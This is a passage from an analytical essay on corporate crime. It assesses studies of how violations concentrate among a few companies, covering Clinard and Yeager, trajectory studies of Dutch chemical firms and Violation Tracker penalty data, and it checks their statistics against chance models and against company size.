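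These percentages count violations, and one case could include as many as five. The concentration does not appear to have been exaggerated by a few companies with many violations per case, because the cases were also concentrated in a small number of companies. Seventy manufacturers had six or more cases each, for a total of 979. Thirty-two of them had six to nine cases each, or 192 to 288 altogether. The 38 companies with ten or more cases therefore had between 691 and 787, or 48 to 54 per cent of the 1,451 cases against manufacturers.

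The concentration varied a great deal by type of violation. The 38 companies committed 65 per cent of the manufacturing violations and 59 per cent of the environmental ones, but only 26 per cent of the labour violations. Mechanical hazards and water pollution violations, most of the latter probably spills, made up 47 per cent of the 38 companies' 892 violations. Eleven of the companies had 188 mechanical hazards between them, and 20 had 233 water pollution violations.

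The 38 companies had long records partly because of the kinds of business they were in, but they also committed far more than their share of violations other than mechanical hazards and water pollution. If those two categories are removed for every manufacturer, 1,180 violations remain, and the 38 companies committed 471 of them, or 40 per cent. That is lower than 52 per cent, but it is still five times their share of the manufacturers.

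### How much concentration chance would produce

Even if all 477 companies were equally prone to offend, some would have more cases than others by chance. The concentration in the study is evidence of real differences between companies only if it exceeds what chance would produce.

If every manufacturer had the same underlying rate of 3.04 cases in two years (1,451 cases divided by 477 companies), and each case arose independently of the others, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution. The share of companies with exactly *k* cases would be *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!, where *m* is the average number of cases per company. The share with no cases would be *e*^(−3.04), or about 4.8 per cent, which is about 23 of the 477 companies.

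| Cases opened against a manufacturer | Companies expected by chance | Companies in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 177 |
| 1 | 69 | 100 |
| 2 | 105 | 63 |
| 3 | 107 | 35 |
| 4 | 81 | 19 |
| 5 to 9 | 91 | 45 |
| 10 or more | Fewer than 1 | 38 |

One of the study's best-known findings is that 83 companies had five or more cases, which is slightly fewer than the 92 or so expected by chance alone. Most of those 92 would have had five or six cases, though. Chance cannot explain the large number of companies with no cases or the 38 with ten or more.

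Under the same model, if all the manufacturers had offended at the same rate, the 38 with the most cases would have had a little under a fifth of the total by chance. They actually had about half.

If cases arose independently, the comparison rules out a single rate for every manufacturer. It does not show that the 38 companies were less honest or worse run than the rest, because some may have had more plants, and some industries had more rules to break or more inspectors to enforce them.

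The cases may not have been independent either. An agency that finds one violation is likely to look for others, and a design fault can affect several models of car. Clustered cases also produce more clean records and more very long ones than the model predicts, even if all the companies are equally careful. Two years is too short a period to distinguish companies that always offend a lot from companies that did so only in those years.

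### Whether large companies need to break the law

Clinard and Yeager concluded that large companies do not have to break the law to compete successfully. They pointed out that about 40 per cent of the 582 companies faced no action from any of the 24 agencies for two years. These companies were among the largest in the country, so good behaviour was plainly not driving them out of business.

T. R. Young, a sociologist at Colorado State University who wrote from a Marxist point of view, responded to the study in *Corporate Crime* (1981), an article with the same main title as the book. He praised the study as pioneering and welcomed its broad definition of crime, which he thought many criminologists would attack. But he objected that Clinard and his colleagues had no theory of why companies offend and had left out capitalism, class and the rate of profit.

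Young himself argued that competition compels companies to offend routinely. On this account, profits fall while the costs of labour, raw materials and taxes rise. The state needs the support of workers and consumers as well as owners, so it then outlaws practices that companies had regarded as ordinary business and sets conditions so strict that companies have to break the law to survive.

In summarizing the study, he wrote that the data covered criminal proceedings, although most were administrative. He also described the 1,553 opened cases as "findings of guilty" and gave 4.2 as the average number of actions filed, when it is the average number completed. These errors make the companies look more criminal than the data show, but his main objection does not depend on them.

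Young asked whether the third or so of companies without a record had obeyed the law or had been better at evading detection. He doubted that any major corporation complied fully with all its labour, pollution, safety, tax and financial obligations. This is a fair criticism, and Clinard and Yeager themselves thought that official actions might reflect only a small part of corporate offending.

The known gaps in the files probably could not, on their own, account for most of the clean records. Suppose that the researchers missed a third of all cases and that every case had the same chance of being missed. A company with several cases would almost certainly still appear in the data, while a company with only one might well not. The distribution in the table then implies that about 38 of the 177 clean manufacturers had at least one missed case, which would lower the share with a clean record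 from 37 to about 29 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because the real gaps were concentrated in areas such as tax and labour. Young's argument depends on there having been many offences that no agency ever discovered, and the study cannot show how many there were.

The short window is a bigger problem for the researchers' conclusion. A company that averages one case every five years has a 67 per cent chance of having none in any two-year period. Many of the 232 companies with no recorded cases may therefore have had cases in 1974 or 1977. If so, the data would support only the weaker conclusion that many large companies can compete for a couple of years at a time without getting into trouble with a federal agency. That is still evidence against Young's claim that large companies must offend routinely, unless they did so without being caught.

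The industry figures weaken the conclusion further for some industries. The 40 per cent is an average across very different businesses, and in motor vehicles, drugs and oil refining only about one company in ten had a clean record. A food company's clean record is little evidence that a car manufacturer could have had one. To find out, one would need to compare companies in the same industry and see whether those that obeyed the law did as well as those that did not.

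Young took the study's finding that larger companies committed more crime in proportion to their size as evidence for his view that crime helps companies grow. He also suggested that companies might stagnate or go bankrupt because they are honest. But large companies may have more cases because they are large, and a two-year study cannot show whether the crime or the size came first. The study also covered hardly any failed companies, so it could not show whether honest companies fail more often.

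The uneven distribution of cases is a problem for Young too. If competition compelled every large company to offend, we would not expect 8 per cent of the manufacturers to have about half of the cases while 37 per cent had none. He could reply that some companies are under more pressure than others, and the researchers found some support for the idea that companies in financial difficulty offend more. But the claim that pressure makes some companies break the law is much more modest than the claim that capitalism forces them all to.

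Young proposed testing his larger theory by comparing corporate crime in capitalist and socialist countries. He believed that crime had fallen after the revolutions in Cuba and China, but he admitted that good data were lacking and that white-collar crime seemed to have survived the revolution in the Soviet Union.

It is harder to dismiss his argument that companies can do great harm without breaking any law, for example by exporting pesticides considered too dangerous to sell at home. If business also influences which acts the law forbids, as he believed, a clean record may partly reflect a company's power over the rules. Counting violations cannot settle this, because the count leaves out harmful acts that are legal.

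## Studies that follow companies over many years

Clinard and Yeager could not tell whether the 38 manufacturers with half of the violations were habitual offenders or had just had two bad years. Answering that requires records of the same companies over a longer period, which also show whether a company's offending is rising or falling. Suppose that one company has 0, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5 violations over six years, and another has 5, 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0, so that each has 12 in total. Either could look blameless in a two-year study, the first company if the study covered the first two years and the second if it covered the last two. An inspector choosing which to visit next should be more worried about the first, because its violations are rising.

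Long studies lose many companies to mergers and failures. A 1986 study by the criminologist Sally Simpson traced antitrust cases from 1927 to 1981 and ended up with only 52 companies.

### Sorting companies into paths

Researchers often summarise long records with group-based trajectory modelling, a statistical method they also use for individual offenders. They assume that each company follows one of a few curves, each giving the expected number of violations year by year. Software then finds the curves, and the share of companies on each, that make the actual records most probable.

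Suppose that 80 per cent of companies are on a low path, with an average of one violation a year, and 20 per cent are on a high path, with an average of four. One company has three violations in each of two years. If yearly counts follow Poisson distributions, the chance of that record is 0.38 per cent for a company on the low path and 3.8 per cent for a company on the high path. Multiplying each chance by the share of companies on that path gives 0.30 and 0.76 per cent, so the probability that this company is on the high path is 0.76 / (0.30 + 0.76), or about 72 per cent. If it has three violations in each of the next two years as well, the probability rises to 96 per cent. With only two years of data, many companies would be hard to assign to a path.

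Researchers run the model several times with different numbers of paths and choose between the results mainly by scores that reward a close fit and penalise extra paths. The groups are a convenient summary and need not be distinct kinds of company, since the method could still divide companies into groups if they differed only by degree.

### Dutch chemical companies

In *Longitudinal patterns of regulatory violations in chemical corporations* (2025), Kluin, Blokland and colleagues applied this method to the 567 Dutch companies mentioned earlier. Marieke Kluin, a criminologist at Leiden University, led both this study and the 2026 review. The companies handle, store or transport enough dangerous material to fall under the European Union's Seveso directive, which aims to prevent major accidents. Inspectors from several agencies visit them together every one to three years, depending on the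 risk, and record the results in a shared national database. The study used the results of 5,975 inspections from 2007 to 2021, about ten and a half per company.

The inspectors recorded 11,079 violations, an average of 19.5 per company, and 93.8 per cent of the companies had at least one. The 213 companies with more than 20 violations made up 37.57 per cent of all the companies and committed 72.36 per cent of the violations. The 63 companies with more than 40 violations made up 11.11 per cent of all the companies and committed 33.60 per cent of the violations. Since nearly every company offended, counting only offenders raises the share of these 63 companies only slightly, to 11.8 per cent.

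Violations were much more concentrated among Clinard and Yeager's manufacturers than among the Dutch companies, with 8 per cent of the manufacturers committing 52 per cent of the violations. Some of the difference is probably due to the length of the studies. A company can easily have a clean or bad record by luck over two years, but luck tends to even out over 15. The Dutch companies also faced regular inspections under the same directive, whereas the American figures combined the work of 24 agencies in many industries.

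The 63 companies received a disproportionately large share of inspections, given as 19.5 per cent in the article's text and 12 per cent in a chart. Even on the higher figure, inspectors found about 3.2 violations per visit at these companies and 1.5 at the others, so extra inspections explain only part of their long records. The 63 companies broke the most rules but were not necessarily the most dangerous, because the researchers had no information on how serious the violations were. As they point out, an employee drinking coffee in a room with dangerous substances counts the same as gross neglect that leads to a devastating fire.

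The model with seven paths fitted best. The table describes them by the number of violations that inspectors found per visit.

| Course from 2007 to 2021 | Companies | Share of all companies (%) | Share of violations (%) | Average violations per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low throughout | 105 | 18.5 | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| Low and falling | 95 | 16.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Steady at about 1.7 | 138 | 24.3 | 24.0 | 1.7 |
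| Falling, near the average overall | 73 | 12.9 | 14.9 | 1.9 |
| Falling from about 5 to 2 | 87 | 15.3 | 25.4 | 3.2 |
| Falling from about 9 to 3 | 33 | 5.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| Rising from the second-lowest level to the highest | 36 | 6.3 | 10.2 | 2.8 |

The 36 companies on the rising path averaged 31 violations each over the 15 years, and the 87 companies whose rate fell from about five to two averaged 32. A ranking by total would treat the two groups alike, although by 2021 the rising group was the worst in the sample and the other had improved a great deal. About three-quarters of the companies with the longest records were on falling paths, and 13 per cent were on the rising one. A regulator that concentrated on the companies with the most violations since 2007 would therefore spend much of its time on companies that were already improving.

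The 33 companies with the highest rate had 8.5 inspections each, fewer than average, so frequent inspections do not explain their records.

Some companies may appear to have improved only because inspectors checked fewer topics on each visit. The researchers built the paths from violations per inspection, which fell from 2.15 in 2007 to 1.71 in 2021. Over the same period, violations per topic checked rose from 0.26 to 0.33.

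### Australian and British companies

Bartlett, Ransley and Forrester (2020), in *Corporate offending in Australia*, studied the 33 large parent companies and 1,908 subsidiaries mentioned earlier. The study covers 1 January 2010 to 31 December 2015, which is six years, although they call it five. They collected offences from public records, mainly from the four national regulators for companies and securities, competition and consumer protection, tax, and employment. The count probably misses many environmental and workplace safety offences, because state agencies also enforce those laws.

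Fewer than half of the 11 industry sectors contained any offender, so some of the 33 groups had no recorded offences. The third of offending groups that committed 76.4 per cent of the offences therefore numbered at most ten, and possibly far fewer, so one company with a large scandal could change the percentage a lot.

The Australian study spans several years, but its researchers call it cross-sectional: it compares companies over a single period and does not trace how each one changed. Because cases can take years to resolve, they analysed offences committed during the period separately from those that regulators or courts finalised in it. They also found that regulators published their data in inconsistent forms, and that the same regulator gave more detail about some types of action than others.

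*Pinpointing persistent polluters* (Hunter, 2023) examined 2,952 companies that the Environment Agency had pursued in England between 2000 and 2016. Together they committed 4,866 environmental violations, and 528 companies, 18 per cent of the sample, committed half of these (2,442). Because the sample contains only offenders, the 528 would be a far smaller share of all companies in England.

The other 2,424 companies, 82 per cent of the sample, committed the other 2,424 violations. If every company in the sample had at least one violation, each of these must have had exactly one on record in 17 years. The 528 companies, which averaged 4.6 violations each, would then be all the repeat offenders, rather than the worst of many companies that offended regularly.

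Chance alone would have produced more repeat offenders. Companies in the sample averaged 1.65 violations. If all companies had the same underlying rate and only those with at least one violation entered the sample, about 55 per cent would have had exactly one. The real figure of 82 per cent suggests that many companies were unlikely to offend twice, while a minority were much more prone to it. Some one-time offenders may have reoffended after the study ended, since a company that the agency first pursued in 2015 had very little time to reoffend before then.

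### Large American companies and Dutch ships

Simpson, Layana and Galvin (2026), in *Patterns of corporate life-course offending*, used trajectory analysis on a broader population of 3,385 American companies from the Standard & Poor's 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and smaller listed firms. They counted alleged accounting fraud, bribery, anti-competitive behaviour and environmental offences in criminal, civil and regulatory cases from 1996 to 2013. Offending companies had between one and 138 incidents each.

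Nearly 85 per cent of the companies never or almost never offended. Another 12.5 per cent offended occasionally, with few incidents a year. The remaining 2.9 per cent, or about 98 companies, offended often, but their rate fell during the study. The Dutch team reports a participation rate of 15.4 per cent, which is the sum of the two smaller groups. If the largest group includes some companies that offended once or twice, the true rate is slightly higher.

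The difference between 15 per cent in America and 94 per cent among the Dutch chemical companies is weak evidence of which companies were more law-abiding. Dutch inspectors visited plants on a schedule and recorded every breach they found, however small. The American figure covers only incidents that became formal cases, and no agency checked every company for accounting fraud or bribery every few years.

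A third trajectory study found a rate between these. *Corporate offending in Dutch inland shipping* (Meester, Kluin and colleagues, 2025) followed 4,036 businesses from 2015 to 2020 and found that 66.2 per cent had at least one violation. A minority of 9.6 per cent committed 49.4 per cent of the violations, but the published summary does not make clear whether that minority is a share of all the businesses (about 390) or only of the offenders (about 260).

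Meester and colleagues found four patterns of offending among the shipping businesses: consistently low, consistently high, rising and falling. Among individual ships, they found no group with a consistently high rate. Persistent offending may therefore have more to do with the owner than with the ship. But an owner with a large fleet could also have a high count every year because different ships had violations each time.

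### The 2026 review

Kluin and colleagues reviewed these studies along with 28 others. They began with a search that one of them had done in 2017 and 2018 for another project, using 22 search terms in eight databases. Of the 72 candidates it produced, 12 qualified. To qualify, a study had to examine criminal, civil or regulatory violations, cover at least five years and be in English or Dutch. In 2024 the team searched again, asked prominent researchers for studies it had missed and followed up references, which brought the total to 33.

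The reviewers could not combine the data statistically because most of the data sets are unavailable to other researchers, so they sorted the findings by the dimensions of the criminal career. As a result, findings reported "in several studies" may rest on very different amounts of evidence. The studies that followed the same companies over time ranged in size from 19 coal companies to 4,621 firms in various industries.

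The most common finding on participation was that larger companies were more likely to offend. The findings on age were too mixed to conclude that companies, like people, tend to offend less as they get older. In one American study, older companies had more years with offences, but younger companies had the higher risk once the researchers allowed for other differences. Two other studies found no effect of age on financial wrongdoing after allowing for the complexity of the company. In Hunter's English data, companies that were new at their first offence were more likely to offend again, which contrasts with the unadjusted American result.

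Seven of the studies found that a small number of companies committed a disproportionate share of the offences. Five are described above. The sixth is an earlier study of the same Dutch chemical industry, so it is not independent evidence. The seventh covered 70 of the largest companies in Sweden from 1999 to 2008. More than 85 per cent had at least one violation, and about 7 per cent, or roughly five companies, had more than 30 each.

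The review also describes how offending varied with the period, seemingly because of differences in laws, enforcement practices and the state of the economy. The reviewers suggest that when a company operates may matter as much as what kind of company it is, which is a good reason for caution about the falling paths in the American and Dutch studies.

The 33 studies provide a narrow range of evidence. Twenty-six are American, and nearly all rely on official records. Nine use cross-sectional or descriptive methods even though they have data for several years, so they cannot show how a company changed. Hardly any follow companies from their founding.

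The reviewers also admit that they may have misclassified whether some studies followed the same companies, because the original articles were vague. They probably misclassified one of two articles on antitrust cases against 384 Fortune 500 companies from 1980 to 1984, since they listed one as following the same companies and the other as not. The review is a useful guide to what researchers have found, but its label for any single study should not carry much weight.

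The 33 studies had little on whether companies specialise in one type of offence, so the reviewers used a separate calculation that researchers had made from Clinard and Yeager's data. Those researchers had scored 14 industries on how evenly their violations were spread over six types of law. A score near 0 means almost all violations were of one type, and a score near 1 means an even spread. Oil refining and metal manufacturing had the lowest scores (0.42) and metal products the highest (0.95). The researchers concluded that offending was general in most industries. However, an industry can score high even if every company in it specialises, as long as they specialise in different types of offence.

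### Whether offending leads to more offending

Several studies in the review found that companies with past violations were more likely to have new ones. One possible explanation, which criminologists call *state dependence*, is that offending changes the company. Managers may learn that breaking a rule is profitable and rarely punished, or a dispute with the regulator may make them less willing to co-operate. Another, called *persistent heterogeneity*, is that some companies are always more prone to offend, perhaps because their work is more hazardous or their management is careless. In that case, past violations help to identify these companies but do not cause the later ones.

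If offending leads to more offending, preventing a company's first violation should prevent some later ones. If the companies with long records were always prone to offend, preventing one violation does little to prevent others unless it also changes whatever makes them prone.

In a 2009 study, Simpson and Schell analyzed violations of federal workplace safety law by 55 American paper, oil and steel companies from 1990 to 2000. When they compared companies with one another, those with more past violations had more later ones. But when they followed the companies over time, the companies had fewer violations in the years after earlier ones.

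Both results can be true of the same data. Suppose company P has 10, 6, 10 and 6 violations in four successive years and company Q has 2, 0, 2 and 0. A comparison of the two would show that a bad record predicts more violations, since P always has more than Q. But within each company, a bad year is followed by a better one. The comparison between companies reflects the lasting difference between P and Q, not an effect of P's past violations.

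Simpson and Schell's results therefore fit persistent heterogeneity better than state dependence, at least for workplace safety. They may even mean that a violation makes a company more careful for a while, for instance because inspectors require it to fix the problem. But some of the fall in violations could come from the method. Even if a company's yearly counts were completely random, a year above the company's average would tend to be followed by a lower one, because the other years have to balance it out. Over 11 years this produces a correlation of about −0.1 between one year and the next, so a weak negative correlation would not show that violations made companies more careful.

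The study is also limited to three industries, and the restraining effect of enforcement depended on the period. Environmental violations showed a similar pattern, but those figures came from the same original data, so they are not an independent test. Inspectors may also overlook a recurring problem. *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections* tracked American factories after citations for serious violations. For some standards, it found much higher rates of repetition when it compared each health or safety inspection only with later inspections of the same type.

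The Dutch paths are evidence that lasting differences between companies do not explain everything. If companies differed only in a fixed tendency to offend, and inspections and rules stayed the same, their paths would be roughly flat, at different levels. More than half of the Dutch companies had paths that clearly rose or fell. Changes in inspection might account for some of the falls, but would not easily explain why 36 companies got much worse while most of the others did not.

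This does not establish state dependence, because a company can change for reasons unrelated to its past violations, such as new management, rapid growth or financial trouble. The Dutch team found no significant link between a company's path and either its type of activity or whether it held enough dangerous material to face the stricter safety duties. The inspection database had no information on size, finances or management, so the researchers could not test the explanations that seem most likely.

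## Penalties recorded against today's largest companies

The studies that follow companies over many years each cover one industry or a few kinds of offence. The main source for a broader picture of today's largest companies is Violation Tracker, a database that the Washington research group Good Jobs First launched in 2015. It lists fines and settlements since 2000 for matters ranging from mortgage fraud and oil spills to unpaid wages and unguarded machines. Mattera and Standaert (2024), in *The High Cost of Misconduct*, counted more than 600,000 cases, which had cost companies over $1 trillion. The database had 685,000 cases by June 2025, according to *Philip Mattera on Tracking Corporate Crime*, an interview with the project's leader in Corporate Crime Reporter.

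### How the database works

The staff collect penalties from about 500 federal, state and local agencies and prosecutors. The federal environmental and workplace safety agencies publish large downloadable files. For most of the others, the staff read thousands of press releases and reports and enter the cases by hand. They also add settlements and verdicts from class actions and some other large private lawsuits. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that they leave out allegations and cases that a company is still contesting.

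Every entry is therefore a concluded case, but not necessarily one in which the company was found to have broken the law. Clinard and Yeager excluded private lawsuits from their count. Including them broadens what counts as a recorded offence, because a company may pay to settle a case that no authority brought and no judge decided.

According to Good Jobs First's *user guide*, the staff also exclude penalties below $5,000 and actions without a dollar penalty. The second exclusion removes most of the Food and Drug Administration's work, because the agency usually makes companies stop selling a dangerous product instead of fining them. The staff also leave out cases against publicly owned bodies, cases against executives alone, and most agreements to clean up old toxic waste sites.

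These rules would have removed most of what Clinard and Yeager found, because agencies then relied largely on warnings and small fines, although $5,000 in the mid-1970s was worth about $29,000 in today's money. The threshold has not been adjusted for inflation and has lost almost half its value since 2000, so the database now includes cases that are smaller in real terms than it did at first.

Agencies usually record the name of the local business they fined, not its owner. Good Jobs First uses software to match these names to more than 3,000 parent companies, then checks the matches by hand. The parents come from lists such as the Fortune 1000, the S&P 500 and the largest foreign firms operating in the United States. A joint venture counts towards an owner only if that owner holds more than half of it.

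The free version assigns each penalty to the company's present owner, even if someone else owned it at the time. The trucking company Overnite, for example, belonged to Union Pacific until 2003 and to United Parcel Service from 2005 until TFI International bought it in 2021. Good Jobs First now lists it under TFI, so a fine from 2010 counts against TFI.

There is a good legal reason to count a company's past penalties against its current owner, since a buyer normally takes on the liabilities of the business it buys. The method is less useful for judging how a company behaves. Bank of America has the largest total of any parent, $87 billion, much of it from lawsuits over Merrill Lynch and Countrywide, which it took over during the financial crisis. Since 2022, subscribers have also been able to see who owned a company when the penalty was announced.

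Good Jobs First also runs a global edition that covers about 60 countries and concentrates on large multinationals. Wikirate's *Violations Tracker Global 500 Most Penalized Publicly Traded Companies 2010 Apr 2025* ranks listed companies by their total penalties in that edition. The data come mainly from regulators' websites, so a company whose regulators publish little will look more law-abiding than it is. Because the ranking includes only offenders, it doesn't show what share of companies offend.

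### A trillion dollars and who paid it

By April 2024, 127 parent companies had each paid more than $1 billion in penalties since 2000. The ten with the largest totals were Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, BP, UBS, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Volkswagen, Johnson & Johnson, Deutsche Bank and the Californian utility PG&E. Together they had paid about $339 billion in 2,070 cases, which was a third of all the penalty money but only about 0.3 per cent of all the cases.

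The 3,000 or so parent companies show a milder version of the same contrast. They account for more than 90 per cent of the penalty money but only about a fifth of the cases in the database. That share is based on Good Jobs First's *top industries* table, which covers everything matched to a parent and whose entries add up to about 129,000.

In an earlier, smaller edition, Good Jobs First reported that 2,800 parents had received 95 per cent of the penalties by value, while about 200,000 smaller businesses shared the other 5 per cent. The parents were 1.4 per cent of the penalised businesses, not of all businesses. The group's claim that this measures how far corporate crime is concentrated within big business goes too far, because the parents include smaller companies that the staff added for their large penalties. Big companies also tend to receive bigger fines and settlements, because their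 offences affect more people and they can afford to pay more.

Financial services is by far the most penalised industry, followed by pharmaceuticals, oil and gas, and motor vehicles. The last three were also the worst industries in Clinard and Yeager's study, which left out banks. Ranking industries by the number of entries changes the order completely.

| Industry | Entries | Total penalties | Average per entry |
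|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 7,780 | $389.0 billion | $50 million |
| Pharmaceuticals | 1,285 | $119.8 billion | $93 million |
| Oil and gas | 6,602 | $55.6 billion | $8.4 million |
| Motor vehicles | 1,117 | $47.4 billion | $42 million |
| Healthcare services | 13,560 | $23.5 billion | $1.7 million |
| Mining and minerals | 15,900 | $2.8 billion | $180,000 |
| Railroads | 8,834 | $0.9 billion | $97,000 |

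Mining has the most entries of any industry in the database but ranks thirtieth by total penalties. Similarly, the workplace safety agency brought more than a third of the cases, but they account for only about $3 billion of the trillion dollars in penalties.

Annual penalties rose from $7.5 billion in 2000 to a peak of $80.6 billion in 2015 and were $52.5 billion in 2023. Mattera and Standaert put the rise at 300 per cent after inflation and conclude that the country has been living through "a continuous corporate crime wave". The totals are weak evidence for a *rising* rate of offending. Nearly a quarter of the money comes from penalties over the mortgage lending and securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Some state agencies could not supply their early records, Mattera told Corporate Crime Reporter, so the data for the first years are less complete. The totals also depend on how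 hard agencies work, and federal penalties fell sharply in 2025.

Only about 2,000 of the cases, or 0.32 per cent, were criminal, but they produced more than 13 per cent of the penalty money. More than 500 parent companies, or roughly one in six, had paid a criminal penalty. That is not far from Fortune's 11 per cent, though Fortune counted different offences and covered ten years instead of 24. The share convicted must be lower, because more than 500 of the criminal cases ended in agreements under which the company paid without having to enter a plea.

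### The fifty companies with the highest revenue

In *Sanctioning corporate crime*, Burns, Lynch and Smith (2024) examined the fines that the 50 American corporations with the highest revenue received from 2016 to 2020. The companies had an average of about 12 violations a year each, and the researchers classed all 50 as recidivists. Sutherland found that 97 per cent of his corporations had two or more decisions against them, but he counted decisions over each company's whole lifetime.

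As with Sutherland's "recidivists", the result shows only that all 50 offended more than once, not that they offended again after a sanction. With dozens of fines each, though, most of them very likely did.

At these rates, we would expect all of them to be repeat offenders. Suppose that one company had a tenth of the average number of violations, or 1.2 a year, and that they occurred independently. It would expect six in five years, and its chance of having fewer than two would be *e*^(−6) × (1 + 6), or about 1.7 per cent. A test of two or more violations in five years would therefore classify an unusually careful company as a repeat offender almost as reliably as a reckless one. To distinguish between them, we need to know how the 3,000 or so violations were divided among the 50 companies and how serious they were, which the 100 per cent figure does not show.

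### Union Pacific and 3M

The companies with the most penalties can be entirely different from those that paid the most money. Protecht, a firm that sells risk management software, analysed the penalties in Violation Tracker from 2020 to 2024. *Financial Violations Make Up Only 7% of Corporate Offenses* (Post, 2025) reports that the railroad company Union Pacific had the most penalties, with 607, followed by the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway, with 503. The manufacturer 3M had only 48 penalties but paid the most, almost $19 billion. Johnson & Johnson paid the second most, more than $18 billion for 24 penalties.

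3M's figures match the database. Good Jobs First's *top 100 parents*, which ranks companies by dollar total and seems to date from mid-2024, lists $19.7 billion in 137 entries for 3M since 2000. Two settlements made up almost all of it. Appel (2025) reports that one was for $12.5 billion over chemicals in drinking water and the other for $6 billion over earplugs that allegedly failed to protect service members' hearing. The other 46 penalties came to roughly $0.2 billion. They include a $5,266 penalty from Minnesota's pollution agency, recorded under clean air law, that was barely above the threshold.

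Both settlements ended lawsuits by people and organisations who said that 3M had harmed them. Neither was a regulatory fine, although press reports of Protecht's analysis called the larger one a fine. Excluding private lawsuits, as Clinard and Yeager did, would remove about 94 per cent of 3M's total since 2000 and drop the company from near the top of the ranking to a much lower place.

Union Pacific's count of 607 penalties is harder to confirm, because it rests on Protecht's own tally and the company has paid too little to appear among the top 100. It is plausible, though. Good Jobs First reports more than 1,000 entries since 2000 for each of the big railroads, because the Federal Railroad Administration enforces safety rules through many fairly small penalties. All the parents classed as railroads have together paid less than $0.9 billion since 2000, so Union Pacific's total must be less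 than a twentieth of 3M's. At the industry's average of $97,000 per entry, 607 penalties would cost about $59 million. Good Jobs First lists a typical small one, the $15,300 that the workplace safety agency charged the railroad in Fresno, California, in October 2021.

Berkshire Hathaway, best known for its investments, came second because it also owns BNSF, another of the big railroads.

Some of Protecht's other numbers, as reported, are inconsistent. Post reports that financial offences made up 7 per cent of all penalties, totalling $69 billion and averaging more than $27 million. Those amounts imply about 2,600 penalties, only 1.4 per cent of the 180,000 that Appel gives. The 7 per cent is probably wrong, since financial offences are about 1.7 per cent of the cases in the whole database. The two articles also give different totals for the period, $345 billion and $354 billion, which looks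 like a copying error. None of this affects the contrast between the railroad and the manufacturer.

The top 100 list contains many more such contrasts. Several entries can describe the same penalty, which slightly inflates the count, but the differences are far too large for that to matter.

| Parent company | Entries since 2000 | Total penalties | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkshire Hathaway | 3,326 | $1.3 billion | $0.4 million |
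| Exxon Mobil | 622 | $3.3 billion | $5.4 million |
| Walmart | 544 | $5.6 billion | $10 million |
| BP | 412 | $36.5 billion | $89 million |
| Bank of America | 330 | $87.3 billion | $265 million |
| 3M | 137 | $19.7 billion | $144 million |
| Visa | 5 | $6.2 billion | $1,250 million |

Berkshire Hathaway has more than 600 times as many entries as Visa but has paid about a fifth as much. BP has paid eleven times as much as Exxon Mobil with two-thirds as many entries, mostly because of the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 people. Outside the banks, a company's rank by amount paid often depends on one or two disasters or scandals, so readers may learn very little from it about what the company does in an ordinary year.

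Good Jobs First also ranks parent companies by their number of penalties of $1 million or more, which keeps many small fines or a single huge one from determining a company's rank. Banks lead this list too, with 225 such penalties for Bank of America, 169 for Wells Fargo and 167 for JPMorgan Chase. Two dozen parents have at least 50. This is probably the best of the three rankings for finding companies with many serious cases, though the size of a penalty is only a rough guide to the harm done.

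Even this ranking partly reflects how many regulators penalize a company for the same conduct. In 2016, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $100 million to the federal consumer finance bureau, $35 million to a banking regulator and $50 million to Los Angeles because its employees had opened accounts without customers' knowledge. Clinard and Yeager would have counted these penalties, and the later ones for the same scheme, as one case.

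### Size, regulators and disposition

A very large company could have a long record even if it were as careful as every other company, so the top 50 study does not by itself show that giant companies are disposed to break the law. Mattera says that any company with operations in the United States has cases in Violation Tracker. That cannot be true of every small business, but it is probably close to true of the giants.

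A large company can expect more fines than a small one even if the two are equally law-abiding. If regulators fined ten violations a year for every 100,000 employees, whatever the size of the company, a company with 300,000 employees would expect 30 fines a year and would be a repeat offender within a few months. A company with 50 employees would expect one fine every 200 years, and about 97 per cent of such companies would have a clean record after five years.

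Dividing by the number of employees does not solve the problem. Walmart employs 1.6 million people in the United States, and its 544 entries come to about 22 a year, or roughly 1.4 for every 100,000 employees. Union Pacific has about 31,000 employees, and its 607 penalties in five years come to nearly 400 a year for every 100,000. This gap is poor evidence that a railroad is hundreds of times more lawless than a supermarket chain, because trains are more dangerous than shops and one agency specialises in fining the companies that run them.

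The database gives little sign that large companies are fined more often than small ones in proportion to their workforce. The 3,000 parents have about a fifth of the cases, and they probably employ more than a fifth of American private-sector workers. This is only a rough check, because the staff may have missed some subsidiaries when matching, and inspectors do not visit large and small workplaces equally often. But it suggests that the largest companies are all repeat offenders mainly because of their size.

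*Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an empirical study in the Texas Law Review, reports that recidivist public companies are much larger than non-recidivist ones but pay smaller fines as a percentage of their revenue and market value. It suggests that the low fines may explain rising recidivism. But size alone could produce both findings. If two companies each pay $10 million for the same kind of spill, the fine is 1 per cent of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales and 0.01 per cent for one with $100 billion. The larger company also has more pipes, so it is more likely to have another spill.

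Size is a much weaker excuse for offences that begin with a decision at the top. Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to cheat emissions tests, which would have taken only a small group of people at a company of any size. At Wells Fargo, many low-level employees opened the false accounts, but managers had set sales targets that many of those employees could not meet honestly. A thousand violations that result from one policy are better evidence about a company than a thousand unrelated mistakes, but the two cannot be told apart by the number of entries or the amount of money.

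A company's size doesn't reduce the harm it does. Customers and workers lose as much from a careless violation as from a deliberate one, and a company with thousands of lawyers and compliance staff should arguably have a lower rate of violations than a small firm. To show that some large companies are more inclined to break the law than others, a researcher would have to compare companies in the same line of business, with similar workforces and the same regulators, and separately count the offences that managers ordered or knowingly allowed. Violation Tracker describes many individual cases, which would help, but its totals and rankings do not sort cases by who made the decision.

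## Offences that are never detected or prosecuted

Every count so far includes only offences that an authority learned of and acted on. Clinard and Yeager thought they had missed up to a third of the federal government's recorded actions, and their count could not include offences that no agency discovered. Researchers have estimated the number of undiscovered offences by reading companies' confidential records and by studying a period when many companies suddenly came under much closer scrutiny than usual.

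### The internal records of three multinationals

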